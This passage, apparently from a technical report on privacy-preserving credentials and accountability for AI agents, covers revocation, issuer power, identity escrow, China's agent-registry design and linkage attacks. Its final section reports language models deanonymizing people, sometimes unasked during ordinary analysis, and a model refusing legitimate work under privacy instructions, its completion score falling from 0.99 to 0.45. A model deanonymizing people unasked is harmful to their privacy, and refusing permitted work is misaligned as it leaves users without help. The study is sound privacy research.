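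Revocation instead makes the credential unusable everywhere. One method uses an accumulator, a single published number that represents all valid credentials. Suppose the bank gives Maria's credential the prime 7 and the reseller's the prime 11. The bank raises 4 to the power 7 × 11 and publishes the result modulo 77, which is 16. Maria's device holds 4¹¹ mod 77 = 37. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows a number whose 7th power is 16 modulo 77, and that 7 is the prime in its credential. To revoke the reseller's credential, the bank leaves out the 11 and publishes 4⁷ mod 77 = 60. Maria's device can calculate its new number, 4, from the change. The reseller would need an 11th root of 60 modulo 77. At realistic sizes, finding such a root is infeasible without the factors of the modulus.

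The bank can also issue credentials with short expiry dates and decline to renew them. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya encode the date in the exponent *e* of the issuer's signature by reserving a different interval for each period. The device proves that *e* lies in the current period's interval without revealing *e*. This avoids publishing and updating an accumulator, but the bank has to reissue every credential each period.

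Both methods require the bank to know which credential to revoke, and it can't learn this from an anonymous showing alone. They work well when Maria reports a stolen phone, but they don't help the airline against an unknown reseller unless someone first traces the showing to its holder.

A one-show credential is valid for a single use. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's version, it includes a serial value that the issuer can't connect to the holder. An online service can ask the issuer whether anyone has used the value before. If the service is offline, the penalty for reuse is that the holder reveals her master secret. The service picks a random challenge, and the holder multiplies it by her master secret, adds a second secret number, and sends back the result. If Maria's secrets are 5 and 6, her answer to challenge 2 is 16, which reveals neither. If she uses the credential again and the challenge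 is 4, her answer is 26. Anyone with both answers can compute (26 − 16) ÷ (4 − 2) = 5, her master secret.

The table assumes that services download the accumulator every five minutes, or that credentials expire after an hour.

| Method | How quickly it stops fifty requests a second | Whether the offender can return |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the pseudonym | At the next request | Only with another permitted pseudonym or a credential based on a new secret |
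| Accumulator | After up to 15,000 more requests | Not through the same issuer, if it refuses to issue another |
| Short expiry | After up to 180,000 more requests | The same |
| One-show credential, checked online | At the second use of each credential | Yes, with any unused credentials |
| One-show credential, checked offline | Only after services compare records | Yes, with a credential based on a new master secret |

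Exposing the master secret is a poor penalty for agents. An agent that loses its connection may retry a payment, and one restored from a saved copy may have no record that it already used the credential. Either accident could reveal Maria's master secret. If her credentials were set up for all-or-nothing sharing, whoever obtained the secret could use all of them. The reseller could buy credentials from people who need the money, and the penalty would fall on them instead. One-show credentials also do nothing about an agent that makes harmful requests but uses each credential only once.

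The airline can best protect seat holds and bookings by blocking pseudonyms. Credits are better for enquiries, where a permanent pseudonym would reveal too much. Revocation is mainly for credentials whose holders have lost control of them. All three fail if a banned person can easily get a new credential, so every such system depends on something that is hard to obtain twice. Mozilla's examples are a phone number, a paid subscription or an account in good standing, though a second phone number may be a small expense for a reseller with forty seats to sell.

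### The power to issue

Whoever supplies these hard-to-copy credentials can also withhold them. This issue became pressing in June 2026, when Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). PACT was not live at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026).

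In Mozilla's account of the design, a site that already knows a user, such as a VPN provider with a paying subscriber, issues endorsements. The user's browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential with an adjustable balance, much like ACT. Either the website or a service shared by many websites can manage the balance. Whichever manages it learns that the endorsement came from an issuer it trusts, but not which one. An agent could carry its user's credentials, or its operator could vouch for it.

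The blog rud.is (2026) accepts most of the cryptography but objects that a few large companies would decide which visitors count as legitimate. It compares PACT to Web Environment Integrity, Google's abandoned 2023 proposal for browsers to prove to websites that they were running approved software. At first, the tokens would let visitors skip a CAPTCHA. As more visitors had them, each site would have reason to treat the rest with a little more suspicion, until people without tokens could hardly use the web. This would happen without anyone deciding on it, so there would be no decision to reverse. The people shut out would include Tor users, security researchers who scan the internet, archivists, and anyone whose browser could not take part.

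The blog also predicts that people would collect tokens in bulk and sell them. Issuers would then limit the number of tokens per device, which requires a stable way to recognise each device. The obvious candidate is a chip controlled by the device's manufacturer. Apple's Private Access Tokens already depend on such hardware.

Mozilla also opposes tying access to approved hardware, and its design is meant to avoid this. Any website could issue endorsements, and each site would choose who manages its limits. A visitor with no endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, as they can now. Mozilla argues that the web is already becoming less open, since sites block VPN users and demand email addresses from people they can't distinguish from bots.

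These replies address the charge of a built-in monopoly better than they address the gradual pressure on people without tokens. Sites choose which issuers to accept, and visitors whom an issuer has refused have no say in that choice. Mozilla concedes that cautious sites may accept only a few well-known issuers, because the design hides which issuer vouched for an abusive visitor. It proposes giving sites encrypted statistics on how much abuse comes through each issuer, which would help a new issuer prove itself. Mozilla's fallback of offering CAPTCHAs is even weaker. Mozilla itself says that bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people do, and a site that believes this has little reason to keep offering them.

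The blog calls for many independent issuers, a right of appeal, and a promise that sites will never penalise visitors without tokens. Taken literally, that promise would make the limits useless, because the reseller's agent could discard its tokens and send as many requests as it liked. A more workable rule would let sites limit visitors without tokens but require each site to keep one way in that needs no outside issuer, such as an account with the site or a small refundable deposit. An airline that issues its own credits has less power over Maria than a shared issuer would, since its refusal shuts her out of only one airline. If the same company also managed the limits for her pharmacy and job board, one mistaken refusal could stop all three errands.

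## Tracing a harmful action to the person or company responsible

Suppose Maria's sub-agent buys a non-refundable ticket for €400. Its credential allowed purchases up to that amount, so the airline accepted the order, but a signed instruction that came with the credential limited the sub-agent to €150. Maria refuses to pay, her card company reverses the charge, and the airline wants to know who owes it €400. The ticket has Maria's name on it, but any agent could have typed that name, so it shows only who was meant to fly.

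To connect the purchase to an agent, a court needs a record of the order that only that agent could have produced. The court also needs a record of whose authority the agent was using, and somebody allowed to read that record, to connect the agent to its principal.

### Linking the purchase to the agent

The airline has the proof that came with the order and could not have changed the price in it afterwards. But if the sub-agent used the same key as Maria's main agent, the proof does not show which of them placed the order. Each agent therefore needs its own key, and a different one at each service.

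The proof also doesn't show what anyone had told the sub-agent to do. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record that could fill this gap. Here is what each could contribute to the dispute:

| Type of record | Who could supply it | What it shows about the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Maria's phone | She asked for a flight below €150 |
| Delegation | Her agent or the sub-agent | The credential allowed €400, but the instruction said €150 |
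| Authorisation change | Maria's phone | She had not approved a higher fare |
| Action | The airline | The sub-agent bought a non-refundable ticket for €400 |

Permissions can change during a task, but the sequence of authorisation records shows what the sub-agent was allowed to do when it bought the ticket. If Maria had approved €400, she could not later deny having done so.

Kühlewind and Birkholz consider an agent's own log insufficient evidence, because an auditor has to judge the agent's conduct. They want a separate auditing service to sign the records and the airline to record the request as it arrived, whatever the agent later reports. For important actions, the auditing service would also register each record in an append-only log, which issues a receipt, so nobody could later deny that the record existed. The log can store a hash instead of the record, but even a hash reveals that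 something happened at that time. The system still fails if the airline refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the system's parts collude.

### An encrypted identity in the booking

In the simplest case, Maria's own phone makes the proof and includes her identity, encrypted so that only a tracing authority can read it and connect the purchase to her. Cryptographers call this technique anonymity revocation or identity escrow. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 credential system offers it as an option.

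Suppose a consumer tribunal is the tracing authority. Its private key is 3 and its public key is 2³ = 8, with all calculations modulo 23. Maria's master secret is 5. When she got her credential, she registered the matching public key, 2⁵ mod 23 = 9, with her bank.

1. Her phone picks a random number, 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 and 8⁴ × 9 mod 23 = 18. Together, 16 and 18 are an encryption of her public key.
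2. The phone proves in zero knowledge that the key inside the encryption belongs to the master secret in her credential. The airline learns that the encryption identifies the credential's holder, but not who that is.
3. The airline stores the encryption with the order.
4. If the tribunal accepts the airline's case, it computes 16³ mod 23 = 2 and divides 18 by 2 to get 9. The bank looks up 9 and finds Maria.

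The division works because 8⁴ and 16³ are both 2¹². Without the proof in step 2, Maria could have encrypted a meaningless number, or framed someone else by encrypting their key.

The airline and Maria's phone also agree on a text stating when the tribunal may open the encryption, such as "if the payment for this booking is reversed". To attach the text, the phone sends two more numbers. One is a second public base raised to the same random number, 3⁴ mod 23 = 12. The other is a check value that depends on a hash of the text and the first three numbers.

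Suppose the hash is 4, and the tribunal has four more private numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 2. The check value is then 16¹⁺³ˣ⁴ × 12²⁺²ˣ⁴ mod 23 = 6, which the phone can compute from the tribunal's public key. If the airline later changed the text to "for any reason", the hash might become 5. The tribunal would then compute 3 instead of 6 and refuse the request. The text can also include part of the exchange with the airline, which ties the encryption to this booking.

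The check value protects Maria from the airline but not from the tribunal, which could skip the check and compute 16³ anyway. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya trust the authority not to do this. But the tribunal learns only a public key, so it still needs the bank's register to get a name. The bank can't decrypt the key, and the airline can't decrypt it or consult the register.

The holder chooses for each transaction whether to include an encrypted identity, so Maria's agent can leave it out of fare enquiries and the airline can require it before selling a ticket. A holder who leaves it out always stays anonymous to the tribunal.

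### Revealing an account instead of a name

The tribunal doesn't always need to learn the user's identity. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya distinguish global revocation, which reveals that identity, from local revocation, which reveals only the user's pseudonym with the credential's issuer.

Suppose a travel club gave Maria a credential and knows her only as a numbered member. When she joined, her phone chose a separate secret for the club, and the club stored the matching public value. For local revocation, the phone encrypts this value instead of her main public key. If the tribunal decrypts it, the club learns which member was responsible for the booking. The club could then cancel her membership, or pay the airline from a deposit she made when she joined. It would not learn her name or be able to use the value to find her accounts elsewhere.

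The distinction wouldn't matter much with her bank, which has her passport details on file next to her pseudonym. Local revocation protects her only if the issuer doesn't know its members' names.

The phone can include both encryptions with different conditions. These conditions could allow the tribunal to reveal the club account over an unpaid bill, but her identity only in a case of fraud.

### Splitting the key and preventing false accusations

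A single authority with the private key could open every encrypted identity it obtained. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya suggest dividing the role among several parties, which is practical because traces should be rare.

Suppose the tribunal, a privacy regulator and a consumer group share the private key so that any two of them can decrypt a ciphertext. They use the line 3 + 2x, modulo 11, whose value at x = 0 is the private key, 3. The tribunal gets the value at x = 1, which is 5, the regulator gets the value at x = 2, which is 7, and the consumer group gets the value at x = 3, which is 9. Any two values determine the line and therefore the key, but one value alone is consistent with every possible key.

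The parties can use the key without reconstructing it. For Maria's booking, the tribunal supplies 16⁵ mod 23 = 6, and the regulator supplies 16⁷ mod 23 = 18. Squaring the 6 and dividing by 18 gives 2, the same result as 16³ mod 23. The consumer group can be offline, but neither the tribunal nor the regulator could have decrypted the result alone.

This is a threshold scheme. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* accepts that such schemes resist abuse better than the Chinese system it describes, but raises several objections. Institutions across a whole country would have to manage, replace and recover their parts of the key. If too few were available, they could not carry out even a legitimate trace. The state would probably also appoint the institutions, so they would be only as independent as it allowed. This last objection is weaker if tracing requires a party outside the government's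 control, such as an organisation in another country.

The system must also not identify the wrong person, a requirement called non-frameability. Neither the airline nor another customer can fabricate an order from Maria, because the proof in step 2 requires her master secret. The tribunal is a greater risk, since it could decrypt the ciphertext and then announce somebody else's public key. It should have to prove in zero knowledge that it used the private key matching its public key, 8, so that anyone can check the result.

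The bank could also lie by claiming that the 9 in its register belongs to another customer. To prevent this, each customer can sign the registration with a key that others already know is theirs, and the bank would have to show that signature in court.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* compares its design with the Mutual Accountability Layer, a 2022 design that requires proof that the system can hold users responsible and that nobody can falsely accuse them, even if the party in charge of tracing is dishonest. Protection against false accusation, known as non-frameability, doesn't stop a dishonest authority from secretly tracing the right person without a good reason. A threshold scheme requires at least one other party to take part in every trace, and that party can refuse or keep a record.

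### Tracing by a monitor or by Maria herself

The BBS pseudonym draft describes a different arrangement. In Kalos and Bernstein's fictitious example, a company has a credential that qualifies it to buy hazardous chemicals. It uses a different pseudonym with each seller, so the sellers can't collude on the prices they charge it or work out a secret formula from its combined purchases. The sellers report every purchase, with the pseudonym and context identifier, to a monitor that checks whether the company is hoarding a chemical by buying a little from each of them. The company gives the monitor its pseudonym secret, which the monitor can use to compute the company's pseudonym at every seller.

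If Maria gave a monitor her pseudonym secret, the monitor could track her at every service that sent it reports, without asking anyone's permission, and she couldn't take the secret back.

The monitor could not place orders in Maria's name by itself, because a valid proof also requires the issuer's signature on the secret, which the monitor doesn't have. But if it colluded with her bank, the bank could sign a new credential containing the same secret, and together they could produce orders under her pseudonyms. A monitor is reasonable for chemicals because the harm appears only across many purchases, but for a disputed ticket it would expose far more than the dispute requires.

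Maria can also choose to reveal her identity. If her phone made the booking and kept the random number 4, she could give it to the airline with her public key, 9. The airline could confirm that the order was hers, without involving the tribunal, by checking that 2⁴ = 16 and 8⁴ × 9 mod 23 = 18. Her other bookings would stay private because the phone used a different random number for each.

| Method | Who can trace | What one trace reveals | Whether it works if Maria won't cooperate |
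|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted identity | The authority, with the bank's register | One booking | Yes |
| Monitor | The monitor, whenever it likes | All activity that services report | Yes, after she has handed over the secret |
| Voluntary disclosure | Maria | Whatever she chooses | No |

Voluntary disclosure works well when Maria wants a refund and has to show that the booking was hers, but not against someone who has committed fraud. Services that face serious losses therefore need the encrypted identity, though they can try voluntary disclosure first.

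### Finding the responsible member of a chain

The sub-agent, not Maria's phone, made the proof for the disputed booking. An encrypted copy of Maria's key would lead the tribunal to her, even though it was the sub-agent that ignored the instruction. To identify the sub-agent's operator, the tribunal needs an encrypted record for each member of the delegation chain.

If the sub-agent knows the earlier members' public keys, it can encrypt all of them itself and prove that they match the chain. An encrypted identity consists of four curve points, which take up 48 bytes each on the curve in the BBS drafts, or 192 bytes in total. The proof adds about 32 bytes for the random number. Records for Maria, her agent and the sub-agent would add roughly 670 bytes. That is less than a BBS proof of about 1 kB, but the total grows with every delegation.

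In schemes that hide earlier members from the sub-agent, the sub-agent never sees their keys, so it can't encrypt them. Each member has to encrypt its own key when it delegates and pass the encrypted key on. If the sub-agent showed the same encrypted key to two airlines, they could use it to link the bookings, so the sub-agent has to disguise the encrypted key each time.

The sub-agent can disguise an encrypted record without reading its contents. To disguise 16 and 18, it multiplies the first by 2 and the second by the tribunal's public key, 8, which gives 9 and 6 modulo 23. The tribunal computes 9³ mod 23 = 16 and divides 6 by 16, which still gives Maria's key, 9. But the check value that attaches the conditions also prevents anyone from altering the encryption, so it would have to be removed. The sub-agent could put the conditions into its final proof instead. That proof would also have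 to show that every disguised record came from the chain. No published security proof covers this combination, so a designer would have to supply one.

Separate records would let the tribunal open only the ones it needs. It could start with the last record, which identifies the company that runs the sub-agent, and ask the company for its signed receipt from Maria's agent. The receipt shows a limit of €400 and an instruction to spend no more than €150. The tribunal now knows that the sub-agent disobeyed, so it doesn't have to open the record that identifies Maria. If the receipt had contained no such instruction, the tribunal would open the next record and ask the agent's operator what Maria had requested.

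This arrangement requires people to trust more parties. The bank has checked Maria's identity but knows nothing about the company behind the sub-agent, so someone else has to vouch for that company. If nobody does, Maria's agent could appoint a sub-agent with a made-up key, and the trace would stop at that key. A sensible rule would make each delegator answer for any delegate that the tribunal can't identify.

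The tribunal could also open the whole chain out of curiosity. Using different authorities for different members would reduce this risk, but the airline would then have to trust all of them. The airline can also count the delegations unless every proof is padded with dummy records so that all proofs have the same number.

### China's division between two agencies

China's national agent-identity system divides the identifying information between government bodies instead of leaving an encrypted name with the service. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls this "split-knowledge binding".

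| Organisation | What it holds | What it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | A reference number and the person's real identity | Anything about the person's agents |
| State Information Center (SIC) | The same reference number and the agents' keys and addresses | The person's identity |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agents' addresses and public keys | Any link to a person |
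| A service, such as an airline | The agent's address and a verified proof for each call that requires one | The reference number or the person's identity |

A person registers through an SIC application, which sends them to the ministry for an identity and face check. The ministry gives SIC a reference number but not the person's name. SIC always receives the same number for that person, but other organisations receive different ones. The person then registers each agent's public key, and SIC issues a credential stating that a verified principal is responsible for the agent. The credential doesn't contain the reference number.

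To trace a booking, a legal authority compels SIC to supply the agent's reference number, then compels the ministry to say whose number it is. Only the legal authority sees both answers. For companies, a service of the State Administration for Market Regulation checks identities in place of the ministry.

Only rules and separate lines of command keep the two agencies from comparing their records, since no cryptographic key prevents it. According to the paper, the ministry's existing identity service already had a mode that returns a reference number without a name, and the agent system was built around it. A threshold scheme would have required changes to the national service.

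SIC holds the records of agents and the ministry holds the names, so a thief who copies only one set can't use it to link an agent to a name. Businesses get no names from this system that they could leak or sell, but they can still match an agent's public address across services.

The public launch was due between July and September 2026, but there is no confirmation that it took place. The ministry's half is running. By July, 40 million people had obtained a digital identity and the identity service had carried out 280 million checks, according to 杭州网's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全* (2026), an account of the service's first year under its new rules.

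Other Chinese projects, separate from the system that divides records between SIC and the ministry, have also begun to identify agents. 每经网's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported in July that more than 2,000 agents had received identity codes under new national standards. 新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reported in September that an agent-identity centre supported by a state research academy had opened on a trial basis in Xiamen.

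### A state that can compel both agencies

The most serious objection to the Chinese design is that both agencies belong to the same state. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* raises this objection and concedes that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. A trace requires two orders and leaves records in two places, but an improper trace is still possible.

The two-agency system could also be abused on a larger scale than Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's. If the state obtained both agencies' complete records, it could match them by reference number and name the person behind every registered agent. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's system, an authority that misused a decryption key would still have to collect the encrypted identities from the airlines, pharmacies and other services that stored them.

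The paper describes several further weaknesses:

- Each agency can log its own part of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to check the whole trace. To do so, it would need the same information that the design keeps apart.
- The system does not notify the person whom the authorities have identified. The agencies don't even know that anyone has been, since each has handled only a reference number.
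- Authorities might begin with serious crime and later use tracing for minor offences or routine surveillance.
- SIC can group all of one person's agents under their reference number and build a profile without a name. A new number for each agent would prevent this, but would make it harder to revoke all of one person's agents together.

In response, the paper recommends regular reviews of who may request a trace, published statistics on how often traces are made, and an independent oversight body that can demand both logs. The system does not yet have these safeguards.

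The paper also considers the combined objection that the system makes everyone's agents visible to the state and offers privacy only from businesses. It replies that registration is voluntary, that businesses are excluded, and that neither agency can identify anyone on its own. Registration is also voluntary under the rules that eleven Chinese bodies issued in November for a blockchain-based identity scheme, though the rules encourage the use of such identities for agents (中国网, *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知*, 2026). But *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that the pressure to register grows as more services require proof. If every airline required it, Maria would have little real choice.

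The paper concludes that such a system is defensible only where courts can credibly restrain the authorities that trace people. If the state is the greater threat, people should control disclosure themselves. Keeping names from companies may be worth the risk where companies are the greater threat, but only if the courts are strong enough. The paper does not say whether China meets this condition, because that would require a legal analysis beyond its scope. Its central defence is therefore incomplete, since the protection against the state depends entirely on whether the condition is met.

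The condition also affects cross-border trade. The paper argues that a country with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the requests go through an equivalent legal process. No agreements yet exist for recognising agents' identities abroad. If Maria's sub-agent booked with a foreign airline, the airline might have a valid proof but find no authority willing to open it.

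Security researchers raised similar objections in an older debate about "exceptional access", meaning special ways for governments to read encrypted data. Abelson and colleagues set out the case against it in reports in 1997 and 2015, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* answers that case in three parts.

| Objection to exceptional access | The paper's reply | How far the reply goes |
|---|---|---|
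| It creates one valuable target for attackers | Stealing one agency's records identifies nobody | It works until someone steals both sets |
| It adds complexity, which creates security flaws | The separation uses institutions, not a new cryptographic protocol | Only part of the way, as the paper admits |
| It sets a precedent that makes government access normal | The design has no answer | It leaves the objection standing |

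The first reply is weaker than it seems, because a person's reference number with SIC never changes. A thief could copy SIC's records this year and the ministry's in five years, and still match them. An encrypted identity has a similar weakness if one authority holds the whole key, because a thief who stole it could open old bookings as well as new ones. Splitting the key among several parties makes theft harder, but a government that can compel enough of them can still open the bookings.

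The hardest problem for every tracing system is the precedent it sets. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's system lets users choose unconditional anonymity, but a legislature could require an encrypted identity in every transaction. Tracing reveals less than reading someone's messages, since an airline, for example, already knows what the agent ordered and the authority adds only a name. A law that limited tracing to purchases above a certain amount would preserve some of that difference, but a later government could lower the amount without changing any of the software.

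### What a correct trace leaves open

A trace can be correct at every step and still lead to the wrong person. If a thief copied Maria's keys and bought the ticket, the signature would be valid and the tribunal would identify Maria. Non-frameability would then count against her, because it means that nobody without her keys could have placed the order. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes precautions against substituting another agent's key during registration, but leaves the theft of keys from a person's own device outside its scope. If Maria had reported the theft before the purchase, an append-only log could show that. For purchases made before her report, the law would have to decide who bears the loss, as it does for stolen bank cards.

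If the tribunal finds a straw principal, the keys are not stolen and the registration is genuine. To reach the person who planned the fraud, investigators need ordinary evidence, such as payments and messages between that person and the straw principal.

Even without theft or deception, someone has to decide who pays for Maria's ticket. She chose the agent and asked it to find a flight. The agent's operator ran software that passed on a €400 limit when €150 would have been enough. The sub-agent's developer built a program that did not follow a signed instruction, and a different company may run that program. The records can show what each party did, but their duties to one another depend on contracts and the law.

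The cause of the mistake may also be hard to establish. Kühlewind and Birkholz's records would show that the sub-agent received the instruction and then bought the expensive ticket. They might not show whether its language model misinterpreted the instruction, followed hidden text on a web page, or had a fault that its developer should have found. If Maria's contract makes her responsible for everything her agents buy, she may have to pay the airline first and then try to recover the €400 from the company that ran the sub-agent.

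## Testing for links that the cryptography does not hide

Even if every proof that Maria's agent makes is sound, the pharmacy and the job board can compare their files. Her pseudonyms won't match, but each company also stores network addresses, times, payment details and the text of every request. The guarantee that showings are unlinkable does not cover these records. A designer can find out how much they reveal by trying to link them before an attacker does.

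### A test with two dishonest services

Such attacks are hard to measure because nobody has a list of who is behind anonymous accounts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, got around this by starting with links they already knew. They took people who had named their own LinkedIn page on the forum Hacker News, or split one Reddit user's history in two, then hid the link and counted how often an attacker recovered it. The designer of a credential system can do the same with test customers:

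1. Set up 1,000 customers at a test pharmacy and 1,000 at a test job board, with 100 people using both. Each person's agent runs realistic errands under a different pseudonym at each service.
2. Save everything the two services would normally keep, including server logs and payment records.
3. Give both files to an attacker, but not the list of the 100 true pairs. For each pharmacy customer, the attacker names a job-board customer or declines to guess.
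4. Count the share of the 100 pairs that the attacker found (the recall) and the share of its guesses that were right (the precision).
5. Remove one kind of information, such as network addresses, and repeat the attack to see how much it depended on that.

Suppose 100 of a million possible pairs are true, and the attacker names 50 pairs and gets 40 right. Its recall is 40 percent and its precision is 80 percent. Fifty random guesses would include a correct pair about once in 200 tests.

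The test includes customers who use only one service because an attacker can match them wrongly. If only 10 people used both services, the same attacker would find about four of them and might still make ten mistakes, so most of its matches would be wrong. The overlap in the test should therefore be close to the overlap the designer expects in practice. Even an attacker that finds none of 100 pairs could plausibly have a true success rate of up to 3 percent, and a better attacker might find more.

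It makes sense to try the test first on a system that leaks, such as China's, where services can match an agent by its public identifier. An attacker with those services' records should find all 100 pairs, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the test.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* accepts this link because a stable public identifier lets others reach the agent. It adds that services never see an identifier for the person, so a pharmacy that recognises one of Maria's agents from its orders does not learn from this which other agents are hers. She could use a separate agent for each errand, but she would have to register each one, and nobody could reach them all at one address.

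### What to compare

The attacker should begin with exact values, which a short program can match, and leave the wording of requests until last.

| What to compare | Example | Remedy | What the remedy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed attributes | City, age band and insurer | Prove only the fact that the service needs | The service can tailor less to the customer |
| Issuer keys and expiry dates | A key that the bank used for only one week | Use one key for longer and give many customers the same expiry date | A stolen key does more harm, and renewals come all at once |
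| Network address | Maria's home connection | Send each errand through a different relay | Slower connections, and some sites block relays |
| Timing | Three errands within a minute | Add random delays | A cheap fare may sell out |
| Payment and delivery | Card number and home address | Use single-use card numbers and a collection point | The card company still sees everything, and the medicine needs a refrigerated locker |
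| Software fingerprint | Browser version, fonts and typing pattern | Use a popular agent with its standard settings | Fewer ways to adapt the agent |
| Content of requests | A cold medicine and a deadline on Tuesday | Tell each service only what it needs | More questions back and forth, and sometimes a worse result |

Partial values count too. A receipt that shows only the last four digits of a card still narrows a million cardholders to about 100.

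### How quickly a crowd shrinks

Suppose the bank has issued credentials to a million people, and Maria's agent reveals four attributes to both the pharmacy and the job board.

| Attribute revealed | Share of holders with the same value | Holders left |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
| Age band | 1 in 5 | 1,000 |
| Insurer | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| Exact expiry day | 1 in 365 | 0.27 |

The last figure is an average. It means that in about three cases out of four, no other holder shares all four values with Maria, so the two companies can match her on these values alone.

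The expiry day narrows down the holder the most, although the services need to know only that the credential is still valid. If the credential shows only the expiry month, about eight of the 100 holders remain possible. If the device proves that the date is in the future without revealing it, all 100 remain possible, though the proof is slightly larger.

Colluding services can compare only what both have seen. If the job board never asks about insurance, they can match holders only by city, age band and expiry day, a combination that about three holders share. But most of the bank's customers don't use both services. If only one holder in a hundred does, a group of 100 matching holders contains only about one person who uses both.

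The multiplication also assumes that the attributes are independent, which they rarely are. If Maria's insurer covered half the people in her city, learning it would reduce the 1,000 only to 500. If it mainly served another region, she might be one of five. A designer should therefore check the size of the smallest groups as well as the average. Lermen and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87 percent of people in the United States.

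### Matching by time

The order of events can link pseudonyms even if everyone reveals the same attributes. *Linking Anonymous Transactions* (Pashalidis and Meyer, 2006) describes how cooperating organisations could exploit this in a "consistent-view attack". Whenever someone obtains or shows a credential, the organisations record the pseudonym, the type of credential and whether it was obtained or shown. Nobody can show a credential before receiving it, so if holders don't lend their credentials, each showing must come from someone who has already received one of that type.

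Suppose a clinic issues prescription credentials to patients under pseudonyms:

| Time | Event | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | The clinic issues a credential for the cold medicine | 12 |
| 10.00 | The pharmacy accepts one | 8 |
| 11.00 | The clinic issues another | 57 |
| 11.30 | The pharmacy accepts one | 31 |

At ten o'clock, only patient 12 has such a credential, so patient 12 must be customer 8. By 11.30, customer 31 could be patient 12 or patient 57. But if each person can have only one pseudonym at the pharmacy, customer 31 can't be the same person as customer 8 and must be patient 57. The limit that stops people from posing as several customers therefore helps the attacker. If the clinic also knows patient 12's name, the pharmacy can learn it.

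With a longer record, the attacker looks for every way of grouping the pseudonyms by person that fits all the events. Pashalidis and Meyer proved that even deciding whether such a grouping exists, apart from the trivial one in which all the pseudonyms belong to one person, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every possible record. But their proof uses artificial records that imitate logic circuits. They expect real records to be much easier, particularly for an attacker with modern software for solving logical formulas, and they left tests on realistic behaviour to later research.

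Waiting before using a new credential makes the attack harder. If the clinic issues 500 credentials of this type a day and Maria waits a day, her showing could have come from any of about 500 other patients. But she would go without the medicine for that day, and a rarer medicine would require a longer wait for the same protection.

Services can also compare when requests arrive. Suppose 1,000 agents each contact the pharmacy and the job board once a day at random times, but Maria's agent contacts the board a few seconds after the pharmacy. The board receives an average of only 0.12 requests from other agents in the ten seconds around her pharmacy request, so hers stands out. Random delays would protect a single errand much better than a daily routine. If her agent contacted the board at a random moment within half an hour of the pharmacy request, about 42 other agents would fall in the same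 one-hour window. But if she repeated both errands the next day, only about two of the 1,000 would fall in the window both times, and after a third day probably none. The companies can narrow the matches this way because per-service pseudonyms let each of them recognize the same customer from one day to the next.

Someone who sees only the network traffic may also learn a lot. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard et al., 2025) studied agents that run on the user's own machine and visit 70 to 140 web domains to answer one question. It tested an attack that uses the addresses visited and the timing of the visits, which an internet provider can see. The attack recovered over 73 percent of the function and subject knowledge in users' prompts and, over several sessions, inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Defences such as decoy requests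 and visiting fewer distinctive sites made the attack 29 percent less effective on average.

These experiments assumed that the user had no VPN or encrypted address lookups. A relay would hide the addresses from Maria's internet provider, but the relay's operator would then see them. Packet sizes and timing would remain visible. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses such data from 2,838 runs of several cooperating agents to infer their task, though it notes that laboratory results may not carry over to real networks.

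### What the requests reveal

If none of the exact values match, an attacker can give both files to a language model. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (March 2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues ran an experiment much like the test with two dishonest services. They made 60 pairs of datasets, with ten records in each dataset and exactly one person appearing in both datasets of a pair. The two datasets shared three general attributes, such as the kinds of product someone bought, and two rarer ones, such as how often the person asked for refunds. A random guess had a 1 in 100 chance of picking the matching pair of records. The table shows how often each model found that pair.

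| What the user asked for | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary analysis, with no request to identify anyone | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Anyone who appears in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| A particular customer's record in the anonymous table | 72% | 85% | 98% |

A random guess would be right one time in ten for the last request. The first row matters even if every company is honest, because an analyst who only wanted to know what makes customers spend more could receive a match that nobody asked for.

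Instructions to protect privacy reduced the success rate to 20 percent or less for every model and request. They also made Claude 4.5 refuse legitimate work, and its score for completing the third task fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Such instructions might prevent accidental matching, but they can't protect Maria from companies that choose their own instructions.

Ko and colleagues also repeated a well-known attack on Netflix film ratings. The models received a few of one person's ratings, with some scores changed and dates shifted by up to three weeks, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 56.0 percent for an algorithm designed for the purpose and 0.1 percent for chance. With eight ratings, GPT-5 reached 99.0 percent.

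The researchers' attempts on real text were less systematic. They chose 40 search histories for their recurring personal details, and an agent with web access identified the people behind 10 of them. It also identified one person in a set of 30 ChatGPT conversations. These cases show that such identification is possible, but not how often it would succeed with ordinary users.

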